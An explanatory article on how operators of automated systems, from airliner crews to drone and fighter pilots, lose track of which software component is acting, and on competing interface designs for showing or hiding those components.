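# Operator Awareness of Which Component Is Acting in Autonomous Systems

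## How an operator can lose track of which component is acting

Operator awareness is an operator's knowledge of what an automated system is doing and why, including which of its components is acting. The operator is whoever directs or supervises the whole system, such as a pilot, a driver, a remote crew or a mission commander. A component is a piece of software that can issue its own commands or answers, such as the route planner or collision-avoidance system on an unmanned aircraft. The acting component is the one whose output the system is carrying out or reporting at a given moment. Operators often cannot tell which component that is. This is an old problem in aviation, and it also occurs in partly automated cars and in software that combines several language-model agents.

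The risk of losing track of which component is acting grows as people steer less. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors automation instead of steering directly. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, divide this work into five roles taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning a course of action, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome. The US military has long wanted one supervisor to manage several vehicles and missions at once. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 unmanned-systems experts about what that person would need. They warn against using automation to monitor other automation, because it gives the supervisor another system to watch.

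### An uncommanded left turn

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is flying straight along one leg of a survey and turns left, though the operator at the ground station gave no such order. At least five sources could have caused the turn, and the right response is different for each.

The route planner may have reached a waypoint or worked out a new path around bad weather. In that case the mission is proceeding, and the operator only has to check that the new route still serves the purpose of the flight and fits the air traffic control clearance. Taking manual control would interrupt a plan that was working.

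When another aircraft comes too close, a collision-avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to turn, climb or descend, and some designs carry it out automatically. The operator should normally let the turn run and tell air traffic control, because steering back could point the aircraft at the traffic again. *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results* (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019) describes a NASA trial of one such design, which locked pilots out of whichever dimension the system was using so that they would not work against an advisory by accident. During an automatic turn, a pilot could still command a climb but could not change the heading without first clicking to disengage. Once the conflict was over, a separate function steered the aircraft back to its course, so a left turn might be this function reversing an earlier avoidance turn to the right.

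The aircraft may also have lost its radio link. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines lost link as an interruption of the control link, or an inability of the pilot to control the aircraft, that leads the aircraft to perform a predictable or planned manoeuvre. The link consists of an uplink for commands and a downlink for the aircraft's status. If only the uplink fails, the operator can watch the aircraft turn for home on a live display, but no commands reach it. The operator's task is then to restore the link and warn others where the aircraft is heading.

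Flight-envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within its safe limits of speed and structural load. The British CAA's guidance *OSO 18* describes a function that keeps the aircraft within an acceptable margin even when the remote pilot's input is wrong. Such protection would seldom begin a turn from level flight. More likely, a gust or a faulty command had already rolled the aircraft too far to the right, and the software rolled it back. If the operator responds by commanding another right turn, the aircraft will reach the same limit. It is better to ease off and find out what caused the original roll.

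Finally, another person may have ordered the turn. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026), a proposed change to the ground-station program QGroundControl, would let several stations share one vehicle. The primary station would have exclusive manual control, but secondary stations could still send commands and missions. The operator at the primary station could therefore be holding the controls while the aircraft follows someone else's command, and would need to talk to the other station to resolve this.

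Engineers usually arrange such sources in layers. A planner at the top sets the route, an autopilot below it converts the route into headings and bank angles, and protective functions near the control surfaces limit the commands that reach those surfaces. When components issue conflicting commands, the system needs arbitration, a rule for which command to carry out. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, gives a simple rule. It ranks the automatic responses to a fault by severity, from a warning through holding position, returning and landing to shutting everything off. When several faults occur together, the aircraft carries out the most severe response. For example, if it is set to return when it loses manual control and to land when it loses the ground-station link, it lands when it loses both.

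This rule ranks only actions, not components. A breached geofence (a virtual boundary), a lost data link and nearby traffic can each put a PX4 aircraft into Return mode. An operator who reads "Return" on the screen knows what the aircraft is doing but may not know why. By default, most of these responses begin with a short hold in place, which gives the operator time to notice and override. The control sticks have no effect during that hold, so the operator has to switch modes, and one who instinctively moves the sticks may conclude that the aircraft has stopped responding.

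### What acted, who has authority, and what to do

In a control room, "What is it doing?" can be a question about which component acted, who has authority over the aircraft now, or what the operator must do. People often confuse these questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

*Plane Failsafe Function*, in the manual for another open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, describes what happens when the pilot's radio signal drops out for long enough. The aircraft begins a preset action, which continues after the signal returns if the pilot's mode switch has not moved. The lost-signal routine is then still controlling the aircraft, although the pilot can again stop it by changing mode. A pilot who assumes that the routine ended when the signal returned will wait for a recovery that won't happen until they change mode.

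An operator can know which station controls a vehicle without knowing which component caused an action. An earlier QGroundControl proposal by Davidsastresas (2025) adds a toolbar indicator that shows which station has control, whether it is the operator's own, and whether a takeover needs permission. MAVLink, the message protocol that such stations use to communicate with drones, similarly includes a refusal for a station that requests control of a vehicle someone else already controls. Neither feature would show the operator that a left turn came from the collision-avoidance system.

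What the operator must do depends partly on how much a component does before it involves a person. Chen and colleagues reproduce a well-known scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only with approval, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person as necessary, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. Components on the same aircraft can sit at different levels. PX4's hold before a return is close to level 6, so the operator has to make a decision within seconds. The automatic turn in the NASA trial is nearer level 7, so the operator's job is to watch that it works. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) includes a design requirement that automation notify the person when its level changes, because the division of responsibilities may change with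 it. Knowing which of the five sources caused the left turn matters mainly because they require different responses from the operator.

### Four ways to lose track

The plainest case is a silent switch between components. PX4 offers this as an option called "Hold mode (no failsafe)". If the aircraft loses its manual control signal while a person is flying it, it goes into Hold as if that person had selected it, with no failsafe state and no alarm, so an automatic hold looks the same as a chosen one. The option is meant for operations in which such switches are routine, such as when one station runs several drones and constant alarms would be a nuisance.

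*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) analyses a robotic wheelchair that had a similar problem. Its obstacle-avoidance mode starts without any request from the driver. A driver who does not notice the change will keep the joystick where it was, and after the detour the chair would continue in the wrong direction. The designers solved this by having the chair steer back to its original heading after passing the obstacle, without announcing the mode change, so that an unmoved joystick still produced the journey the driver intended. This is a point in favour of hiding components from their users, but it has a drawback. After a detour, the same joystick position refers to the old heading rather than the direction the chair is facing.

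Awareness also suffers when several components share one display or voice. In April 2006 a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its engine lost fuel. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the ground station had an audible warning for engine failure but used the same tone for every other warning, so the crew could not tell from the sound what was wrong. A separate indicator for each component helps only if it is noticeable and accurate. The NASA trial had status boxes for automatic avoidance and automatic return, and all five pilots who flew with them wanted them made more noticeable. Once per session the researchers staged a failure in which the display showed avoidance as engaged while the aircraft did nothing. Pilots took 6.5 seconds to notice. They needed almost 15 seconds to send the avoiding manoeuvre themselves, compared with about 6 when they flew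 manually throughout, and the requirement for a first advisory was 5 seconds. Five pilots is a very small sample, but they had no other traffic or second task to distract them, so the delays would probably be longer in busier conditions.

Sometimes no single component is responsible for a command, because the command blends input from several. The wheelchair's safety module sits between the joystick and the motor. It passes harmless commands unchanged and sets the speed to zero if the chair is about to hit something. Above it, the avoidance software projects the path that the joystick implies, works out which side of a doorpost that path runs on, and chooses a speed and steering angle to match. Both the driver and the software therefore shape the resulting curve. Blending also worries aviation regulators. In the consultation text *RPAS Flight Control Systems* (2016), EASA asks that envelope-protection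 limits, in combination with other parts of the flight control system, leave no lingering oscillation in the commands. An operator who saw such an oscillation could not trace it to one component, since each might be working as designed.

Control can also move between stations. The Nogales crash began when the pilot transferred control from one console to the one next to it. The second console had a lever that controls fuel when a pilot uses it and the camera's iris when a sensor operator does. The lever was in the fuel-cutoff position, so the engine stopped when that console took over. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist for the switch and the absence of a flight instructor. The pilot knew which console had control because he had just made the transfer, but he did not know that the new console had immediately commanded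 a fuel cutoff.

### Trust, mode awareness and mode confusion

In this field, trust is a person's willingness to rely on a component without checking everything it does. An operator who cannot tell which component made an error cannot tell which one to trust less. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a component and how reliable it is. McDermott and colleagues hold that a system supports calibration when it indicates when, and how much, to trust it in a given context. Calibrating trust in a system with many parts requires a separate record for each part, and whether people keep separate records is an experimental question.

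Mode awareness, a concept from research on airline cockpits, means knowing which automation mode is active, what it will do next and what it leaves to the person. An operator can know all this without knowing which component is behind the mode. Mode confusion is acting on a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in, and it can lead the operator to give a wrong command.

Bredereke and Lankenau give mode confusion a mathematical definition, which turns on what the operator expects. They treat the machine and the operator's mental model of it as two processes. A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process may refuse once s has happened. The machine P fits the mental model S if

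traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

A machine matches the operator's mental model if it does only what the model allows and always does what the model requires. Mode confusion occurs when the safety-relevant behaviour the operator perceives does not match the model in this way. The operator may have learned the system wrongly, left something important out of a simplified picture of it, missed a signal, or lost track while reasoning from a correct picture.

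An operator can be surprised well after the error occurs. In one of their small examples, the machine has four modes and the user's model has only three. Four presses of button a give the outputs x, y, z, x in both. If the second press is b instead, the machine gives x, y, z, z while the model still predicts x, y, z, x. The model stops matching the machine at the second press, but the user finds out only at the fourth, when the outputs first differ. An operator startled by a left turn may likewise have been wrong about the state of the aircraft for some time.

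Under this definition, an operator who knows that any of five components might turn the aircraft, and so expects nothing in particular, is not confused when it turns, only unaware of the cause. Bredereke and Lankenau still see a problem with this, because keeping several possibilities in mind can be more than a person can manage, and they recommend a visible signal whenever the software makes a choice of its own. But they also count two modes as different only if the system may behave differently in the future, so an operator loses nothing by confusing two components that would do exactly the same thing from then on. In practice, the components' later behavior often differs. For example, the screen can read "Hold" both when a PX4 aircraft is holding position because of a satellite-navigation fault and when it is holding because it crossed a precautionary boundary. In the first case the aircraft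 can resume its mission if the fault clears in time, but in the second it stays there until someone switches mode.

There are three competing views of what the operator needs. One is that the interface should always show which component is acting, because the right response depends on it. Another is that the operator should deal with a single system that behaves and communicates consistently, and should not have to learn its parts. The third is that the operator needs clear duties and guaranteed limits on what the system can do, whichever component is in control.

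## The case for always showing which component is acting

The argument for always naming the acting component comes from research on airline cockpits. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, which was far more automated than their previous aircraft. The pilots were enthusiastic about the automation but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload, their errors and their ability to manage a flight. Wiener summarized their difficulties in the three questions crews asked most often, which were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" A pilot can hardly answer any of these without knowing whether "it" is the autopilot, the autothrottle that sets engine thrust, or the computer that follows the planned route.

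These difficulties persisted beyond the first years of the new cockpits. About a decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed pilots of Boeing 757s and 767s at another airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. They found remarkably similar attitudes, although pilots felt more comfortable with the automation as they gained experience.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, connected Wiener's questions to mode error, which means acting in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of someone watching a film who presses "mute" on a universal remote to silence the television. Nothing happens because the remote is still set to the video recorder.

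The main reason to show the acting component all the time, instead of on request, is that automation can change modes by itself, and an operator who does not know that anything has changed has no reason to ask. Cockpit automation, for example, can change modes when it reaches a target altitude or when the aircraft nears a limit, so a pilot can go wrong even by doing nothing. With a remote control, losing track of the mode does no harm until the person presses something.

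### Pilots and the flight management system

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can automatically follow a planned route and altitude profile. Pilots instruct it by typing a whole flight path into a keyboard unit or by using a panel of knobs and buttons to set a single heading, speed or altitude.

The researchers first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand, including 54% of pilots new to computerised cockpits and 11% of those who had flown one before. With so few replies, the percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general, but the incidents the pilots described are more informative.

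Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, the airspeed drifted out of range, and the system switched modes to correct it. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically.

Another ten reports concerned pilots who lost track of which target the aircraft was following. In one example, the aircraft reaches the point where its programmed descent should begin but stays level and slows down, because the pilot forgot to select a lower altitude on the panel. The panel setting overrides the programmed path by design, so a pilot who checks only the path will find nothing wrong with it.

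Pilots tended to think of the keyboard unit and the panel as separate systems, although engineers had designed them to work as one. When short of time, pilots switched to the panel. Sarter and Woods attributed this partly to training and displays that did not make the integration clear. The finding is therefore weak evidence for showing components separately, but it suggests that operators will divide a system into parts even when its designers do not.

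The researchers then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and some of the tasks tested whether the pilot knew who or what was in charge of the aircraft.

The clearest result came from a question about aborting a take-off. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the engines to take-off thrust, and if a pilot pulls the levers back, it advances them again. A pilot who wants to stop at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect it. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort at that speed. Sixteen of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle, and one of the four who did mentioned it only because they believed it was standard procedure. Sarter and Woods concluded that 65% of the pilots did not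 realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust. Another 15% could explain this afterwards but had not applied it when answering.

The pilots were describing what they would do, and in a real abort they might have felt the levers move. Two said they would hold the levers back just in case. Even so, the feature in question was not obscure, and some pilots were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge. One said after the session, "I never knew that I did not know this."

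During the take-off roll, the 737's display already shows "N1" while the autothrottle is setting take-off thrust and "THR HOLD" once the pilot can override it. Only five of the 20 pilots expected to see both, and three could not predict either. N1 is a measure of engine speed, so the pilot has to remember which component controls it. A display that read "autothrottle has thrust" would give the pilot less to remember.

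In another test, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope symbols vanished from the display the pilots were using to fly the approach, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a problem.

Without a noticeable signal, crews tend to learn what the automation is doing from the aircraft's behaviour. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that pilots usually detect a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. They found that such surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding command, when users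 have gaps in their understanding of it, and when it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. Labels showing which component is acting can improve that feedback, and over time they may help users fill the gaps in their understanding.

### Comparing the machine with its display

Andre and Degani show that better training cannot solve the whole problem, because a display can leave even a perfectly trained user unable to predict what the machine will do. They map every state the machine can be in and every event that moves it from one state to another, then compare this map with what the user can see.

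Their example comes from Degani's own driving. In slow motorway traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal on the exit ramp, expecting to coast down to a low speed before a bend. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

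Andre and Degani divide the system into five levels:

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Controls speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored but not engaged | Controls speed |
| 4 | Engaged at a set speed | Overrides it with the accelerator |
| 5 | Engaged and controlling speed | Idle |

On the exit ramp the car was at level 4, but Degani behaved as if it were at level 1 or 2. The car had no indicator to show that cruise control was engaged, and its switches looked the same at levels 2 and 4. When the driver releases the accelerator, the car keeps slowing down at level 2, but at level 4 it slows to 40 and then moves to level 5 by itself. Even a driver who had memorized the whole table could not tell from the controls which would happen.

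The test can be written in symbols. Let d(s) be what the user sees when the machine is in state s. The display is adequate if, for any two states s and t with

d(s) = d(t),

the same event always leads to the same behaviour. Levels 2 and 4 fail this test. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion, by contrast, compares the machine with the operator's mental model of it. Here the model can be entirely correct, and the user still lacks the information needed to apply it.

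The analysis assumes that the user should not have to remember what happened earlier. That is a strict requirement, since a driver who remembered pressing the button would have known what would happen. But Degani forgot within ten miles, and when several people share a system, one may never have known what another had set.

The example also shows that labeling only the acting component would not be enough. The driver controls the speed at both levels 2 and 4, so a label reading "driver" would be correct at both and would not have helped on the exit ramp. Degani needed to know that the cruise control would take over at 40.

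In other cases, operators cannot tell which component is acting. Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pulling back on the control column stops the autopilot from trimming the nose down but does not stop MCAS, the software involved in two fatal crashes. A pilot who cannot tell which of the two is trimming therefore cannot predict whether pulling back will help.

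### What a label is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A system has two components. Component A takes 70% of the actions and gets 99% of them right. Component B takes the other 30% and gets 80% right. Checking an action takes the operator 1 unit of effort and catches any error. An uncaught error is as bad as spending 10 units of effort.

Without labels, the operator has to treat every action alike. The chance that an action is wrong is

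0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067,

so never checking costs 0.067 × 10 = 0.67 per action on average. Checking everything costs 1, and checking a random share of the actions costs something in between. The best policy is never to check.

With labels, the operator can treat the components differently. An unchecked action by A costs 0.1 on average, which is less than a check. An unchecked action by B costs 2, which is more. The operator should therefore check only B, at an average cost of

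0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37.

The label is worth the difference, 0.30 per action, and reading it must cost less than that.

This gain exists only because the components differ enough in reliability. Checking a component is worthwhile when its error rate is above the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error, which is 10% here. If B's error rate were 5%, the operator would check neither component, and the label would save nothing. If B's error rate were above 10%, the label would become more valuable as that rate rose, up to 0.63 per action at 31%. Above 31%, an operator without labels would do best to check everything, and the label's value would stay at 0.63.

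The operator also has to know roughly how reliable each component is and notice the label. An operator who notices it on only half of B's actions, and lets the others through, gains 0.15 instead of 0.30.

Signaling only when B acts might demand less of the operator, who would have something to read on only 30% of actions. The burden of each reading could then be as high as 1 before it cancelled the benefit. But the absence of a signal would have to mean that A was acting, so a broken indicator would look the same as the reliable component at work. The vanished glideslope symbols are a reason not to rely on a missing signal.

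The arithmetic covers only the decision whether to check. It leaves out the benefit during the unexplained left turn, when the operator's best response depends on which component caused the turn.

### What the display has to show

A design that follows this view has to show the acting component's name on the screen and also announce any switch that the operator did not command. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch for these announcements, because pilots' eyes are often busy.

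The system also has to show which component will take over next and what will trigger the change. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) calls for clear indications of the current state, impending transitions, and unmet conditions for a transition. The last of these would have helped in the simulator study, where eight of the 20 pilots engaged the automatic approach without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

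Finally, the operator needs a visible history. Sarter and Woods add "How did the system get into its present mode?" to Wiener's three questions. They propose a display that traces the automation's past instructions and behaviour and projects what it will do under the current settings. The projection is harder to build because the automation's next actions depend on events that have not happened yet.

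For the unmanned aircraft that turned left, such a display might show that collision avoidance is commanding the turn, that the return-to-course function will take over once the traffic has passed, and that the route planner was in control until eight seconds ago. An operator who had been looking at another vehicle could then work out what had happened.

Designers could also reduce the number of modes, so there is less to display. Sarter and Woods recommend this, but they acknowledge that customers want different things and that the most efficient method varies with the circumstances. They are less keen on requiring every person and machine in the team to agree to each input before it takes effect. That would keep everyone informed, but it would require much of the effort automation is supposed to save.

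### What it assumes about attention

The view assumes that operators will look at the labels, understand them and have time to do both. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, describes a study of where pilots look, in which twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip while cameras tracked their eyes. At three points, the researchers displayed a false mode indication to see whether the pilots would notice. In the finished study, the pilots watched basic flight parameters far more than the mode indications, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at an indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, make the more general point that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it.

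These findings count more against small, coded labels in a corner of the screen than against labels in general. Supporters of always showing the active component can reasonably argue that pilots ignored the mode indications because they were hard to notice and took effort to interpret. But fixing this means making the labels more prominent, and prominent labels compete for attention with everything else the operator needs to see.

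The competition is worst when something goes wrong. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle, in which the demands on a crew's attention and communication grow as their situation worsens. The effort an interface requires therefore tends to come when people have the least to spare. In the example above, suppose the effort of reading a label is equivalent to a loss of 0.1 on a quiet flight and 0.4 in an emergency. With the label worth 0.30, the operator would do better to ignore it in the emergency. But errors usually do more harm in an emergency too. If an uncaught error meant a loss of 20 instead of 10, an operator without labels would have to check everything, and the label would be worth 0.56, which is more than the 0.4 lost by reading it.

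## The case for presenting one system to the operator

The effort of reading labels grows with the number of vehicles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control of an aircraft passes between components every two minutes and that the operator needs three seconds to read and understand the new label. This would take 2.5% of the operator's time with one aircraft and 30% with twelve, in addition to the time needed to look at camera pictures and answer messages. Most of these changes would need no response, because the aircraft would avoid some traffic and return to its route.

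A commander of many vehicles thinks in terms of goals, such as watching a road or guarding a base, and mostly needs to know whether each goal is being met. Cook and Smallman complain that work on autonomy often neglects the support such a commander will need. Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, at the German Aerospace Center, designed an interface for managing several drones from a fighter cockpit. In their design, people define the objectives, set priorities and make the decisions that call for human judgement. A pilot can do all this without knowing which program planned a route.

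Knowing about the parts is also of limited use when the operator can do little about them. Nobody can repair a route planner during a mission. The operator can change the goal, send another vehicle or recall the first, and information that does not affect those choices is a distraction. The parts also change with each software update, while an order such as "watch this building" can stay the same for years.

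### How a play works

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a control station built on this principle. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that it supports one person in managing a dozen simulated vehicles that defend a military base. The operator directs them with "plays". As in team sports, a play is a pattern of action with a name, and a short call sets it in motion. To put a building under surveillance from the air, the operator and the software go through these steps:

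1. The operator picks the type of play and the place, using a mouse, a touchscreen or speech.
2. An intelligent agent recommends a vehicle, taking into account its travel time and fuel.
3. A planning algorithm works out the best route to the building, avoiding no-fly zones.
4. The map shows the proposed route as a dashed line. The operator approves the plan or amends it, for example by choosing another vehicle, sensor or circling pattern.
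5. The vehicle sets off, and a monitoring program alerts the operator if it is going to be late.

*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes the recommending agent, the route algorithm and the monitor as separate pieces of software, but the operator deals only with the play. If the monitor warns that the vehicle will be late, the agent may have picked a slow vehicle or the algorithm may have picked a long route, but the usual remedy in either case is to send another vehicle. This differs from the unexplained left turn, where each possible cause called for a different response.

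Replacing the vehicle doesn't help when the replacement would have the same problem. If the route algorithm uses an outdated no-fly zone, it will send the second vehicle on the same detour. An operator who knew that the algorithm was at fault could steer the vehicle by hand, which IMPACT allows. The station also lets the operator build a play from scratch or add a constraint that the software may not account for, such as poor visibility. Hiding the components is therefore only the default, and the operator can take over as much of the work as the situation requires.

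In one experiment, eight people each completed four one-hour trials with twelve simulated vehicles. They performed better with IMPACT's interface than with a baseline, and preferred it. This is encouraging for plays, but the two interfaces differed in many ways, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from hiding components.

An earlier, smaller trial gives a reason for caution. Six operators could call plays by mouse, touch or speech. The speech recogniser got about 22% of words wrong, and the touchscreen sometimes needed several taps to register one. Only two operators used speech during the mission. Only one used touch, and that operator never completed a play correctly with it. The rest kept to the mouse. They could avoid the unreliable inputs because they could tell them apart, but an operator cannot avoid an unreliable planner they cannot see.

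### Passing tasks between a person and an agent

A play controls vehicles, but the operator also has to keep track of the tasks that the plays are meant to accomplish. IMPACT's Task Manager tracks these tasks. *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) describes how an intelligent agent picks up mission events from the chat messages and posts an icon for each resulting task. The display shows each task's priority, how recent it is and whether anyone has completed it.

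In the original design, a solid circle around an icon marked a task as the operator's, a dotted circle marked it as a teammate's, and a mixed line marked it as shared. The teammate could be a person or a software agent. Clicking the icon opened a window with the message that had triggered the task and a list of subtasks, which the operator could assign to the teammate or trade.

The Task Manager's developers also proposed a "working agreement", a set of rules fixed in advance about which tasks the agent takes and under what conditions. The operator can still give the agent a task or take one back. In their concept, selecting a task in the agent's queue could bring up all the information a person would need to do it. This matters for awareness because an operator who takes over a half-finished task needs to know what remains to be done, which they could not learn from the name of the program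 that did the first half.

The laboratory tested two ways to divide such work in a study with 24 participants. Each defended the simulated base with a teammate, who was another person for half the participants and an autonomous agent for the rest. In one arrangement, the participant supervised and directed the teammate. In the other, the two divided the work by role. Every participant tried both. Dividing the work by role improved team performance on every measure and reduced workload.

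Teams with an autonomous teammate performed as well as teams of two people, but participants communicated more with a human teammate and rated that teammate higher for trust and reliability. The finding about roles supports the case for delegation, since operators did better when they did not have to direct everything. That finding is about performance, though, and operators' comments on the Task Manager show more clearly what they wanted.

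Participants liked the interface, giving it average ratings between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 on the qualities that Frost, Ruff and Behymer report. They complained about having to open a window to see how far a task had got and check the circle around each icon to see whose it was. They wanted to see the division of work at a glance. They disagreed about whether a teammate's tasks should appear in the Task Manager, but all wanted to be able to look those tasks up.

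The redesign follows these comments closely. Its main window has one column for the operator's own tasks and another for shared ones, and clicking reveals a column for each teammate. The old design's dotted circle showed only that some teammate had the task, while the new columns show which teammate has it, so the design also works for larger teams. The researchers had not yet compared the two versions in an experiment.

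These operators wanted to know who was responsible for each task, but did not ask which algorithm had planned a route. Designers could therefore reasonably present each unit to which the operator assigns work as "one system". The operator would see an autonomous teammate with its own tasks, but not the planner and monitor inside it.

### An aircraft that changed its software in flight

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. In these drones, even the software that acts as the teammate is replaceable. The argument for short, goal-level orders is especially strong for fighter pilots because they are also flying their own aircraft.

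On 24 February 2026 the defence company Anduril flew its YFQ-44A drone with mission software from two companies in one flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, began a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own program, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which completed the same tasks before the aircraft landed. Shield AI (2026) announced that Hivemind had met all its test points, including handling updates to the mission in flight. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) mentions a similar switch on another drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, between Hivemind and a government-owned program.

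The switch depended on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which separates two kinds of software and sets a common standard for connecting them. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out the pilot's orders, and one Air Force officer called it "essentially the pilot in the seat". Flight autonomy handles basic flying and keeps the aircraft safe. Because of the common standard, a company can write mission software for any compliant aircraft, and the Air Force can update that software often without putting basic airworthiness at risk. In a typical unmanned aircraft's layered software, changing the mission software amounts to replacing the planner at the top and leaving the autopilot below it alone. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that on the first CCAs, the mission software will handle only air-to-air weapons and communication with crewed aircraft, which includes receiving orders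 and sending back sensor data.

The Air Force wants mission programs to be interchangeable for commercial and military reasons. If only the manufacturer could write software for an aircraft, the Air Force would depend on that company for every improvement. In the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026), Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying the aircraft, says he wants to put the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft, whichever company wrote them. New tactics could then reach the whole fleet quickly. Shield AI later said that software coordinating several aircraft under human supervision would also reduce the operator's workload. That is plausible given the results from IMPACT, though the company has an obvious interest in the claim.

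Public accounts of the February flight do not describe what the operators saw when the software changed, or whether the display named the program in control. The test team had planned the switch, so they presumably knew which program to expect. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that, in a test of General Atomics' competing YFQ-42A the same month, the team activated the mission software, Sidekick from Collins Aerospace, from a ground console, and an operator then sent it commands for more than four hours. A fighter pilot who takes charge of a drone already in the air may have neither a test plan nor a console activation to show which program is in control.

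In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production and chose six companies to compete to supply the mission software, as Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports. Anduril, whose Lattice had not been in contention for the first batch of aircraft in February, was selected with Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to name a primary supplier by summer 2027, but it can still buy licences from any of the six over six years, so aircraft in the same fleet could run different software. All the software must comply with A-GRA, according to Airforce Technology's *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*.

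In October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A drone from the cockpit for the first time. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as a "quarterback", the player who calls the plays in American football. The pilot gave high-level directives, which software on the drone interpreted and carried out.

The YFQ-44A fired live weapons in tests in July, and the YFQ-42A had followed by 1 December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Two of each flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *UAV trợ chiến Mỹ tự bay gần 2.900 km*, and an Air Force spokesperson confirmed the move on 3 December. The Air Force wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032.

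### When the same order produces different behaviour

One objection to interchangeable software is that two programs may respond differently to the same order. Suppose a pilot tells a drone to keep an unidentified aircraft away from a refuelling tanker. One program sends the drone out to meet the aircraft, while the other keeps it beside the tanker unless the aircraft comes close. Either could be a reasonable way to obey. But a pilot who is used to the first program will expect the drone to be far out in front, and may position their own fighter accordingly.

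The competition makes such differences likely. The Air Force wants to choose between algorithms because it expects some to fight better than others, and they can hardly do that if they all behave alike. A display that looks the same whichever program is running would fail Andre and Degani's test, since the same order could lead to different behaviour with nothing on the screen to explain it.

The pilot would also have few ways to correct the drone if it did something unexpected. Anduril did not design the YFQ-44A for remote piloting, and Janes quotes the company describing the operator as "on the loop" but not in it. The pilot can give the drone another order or send it home, but cannot steer it.

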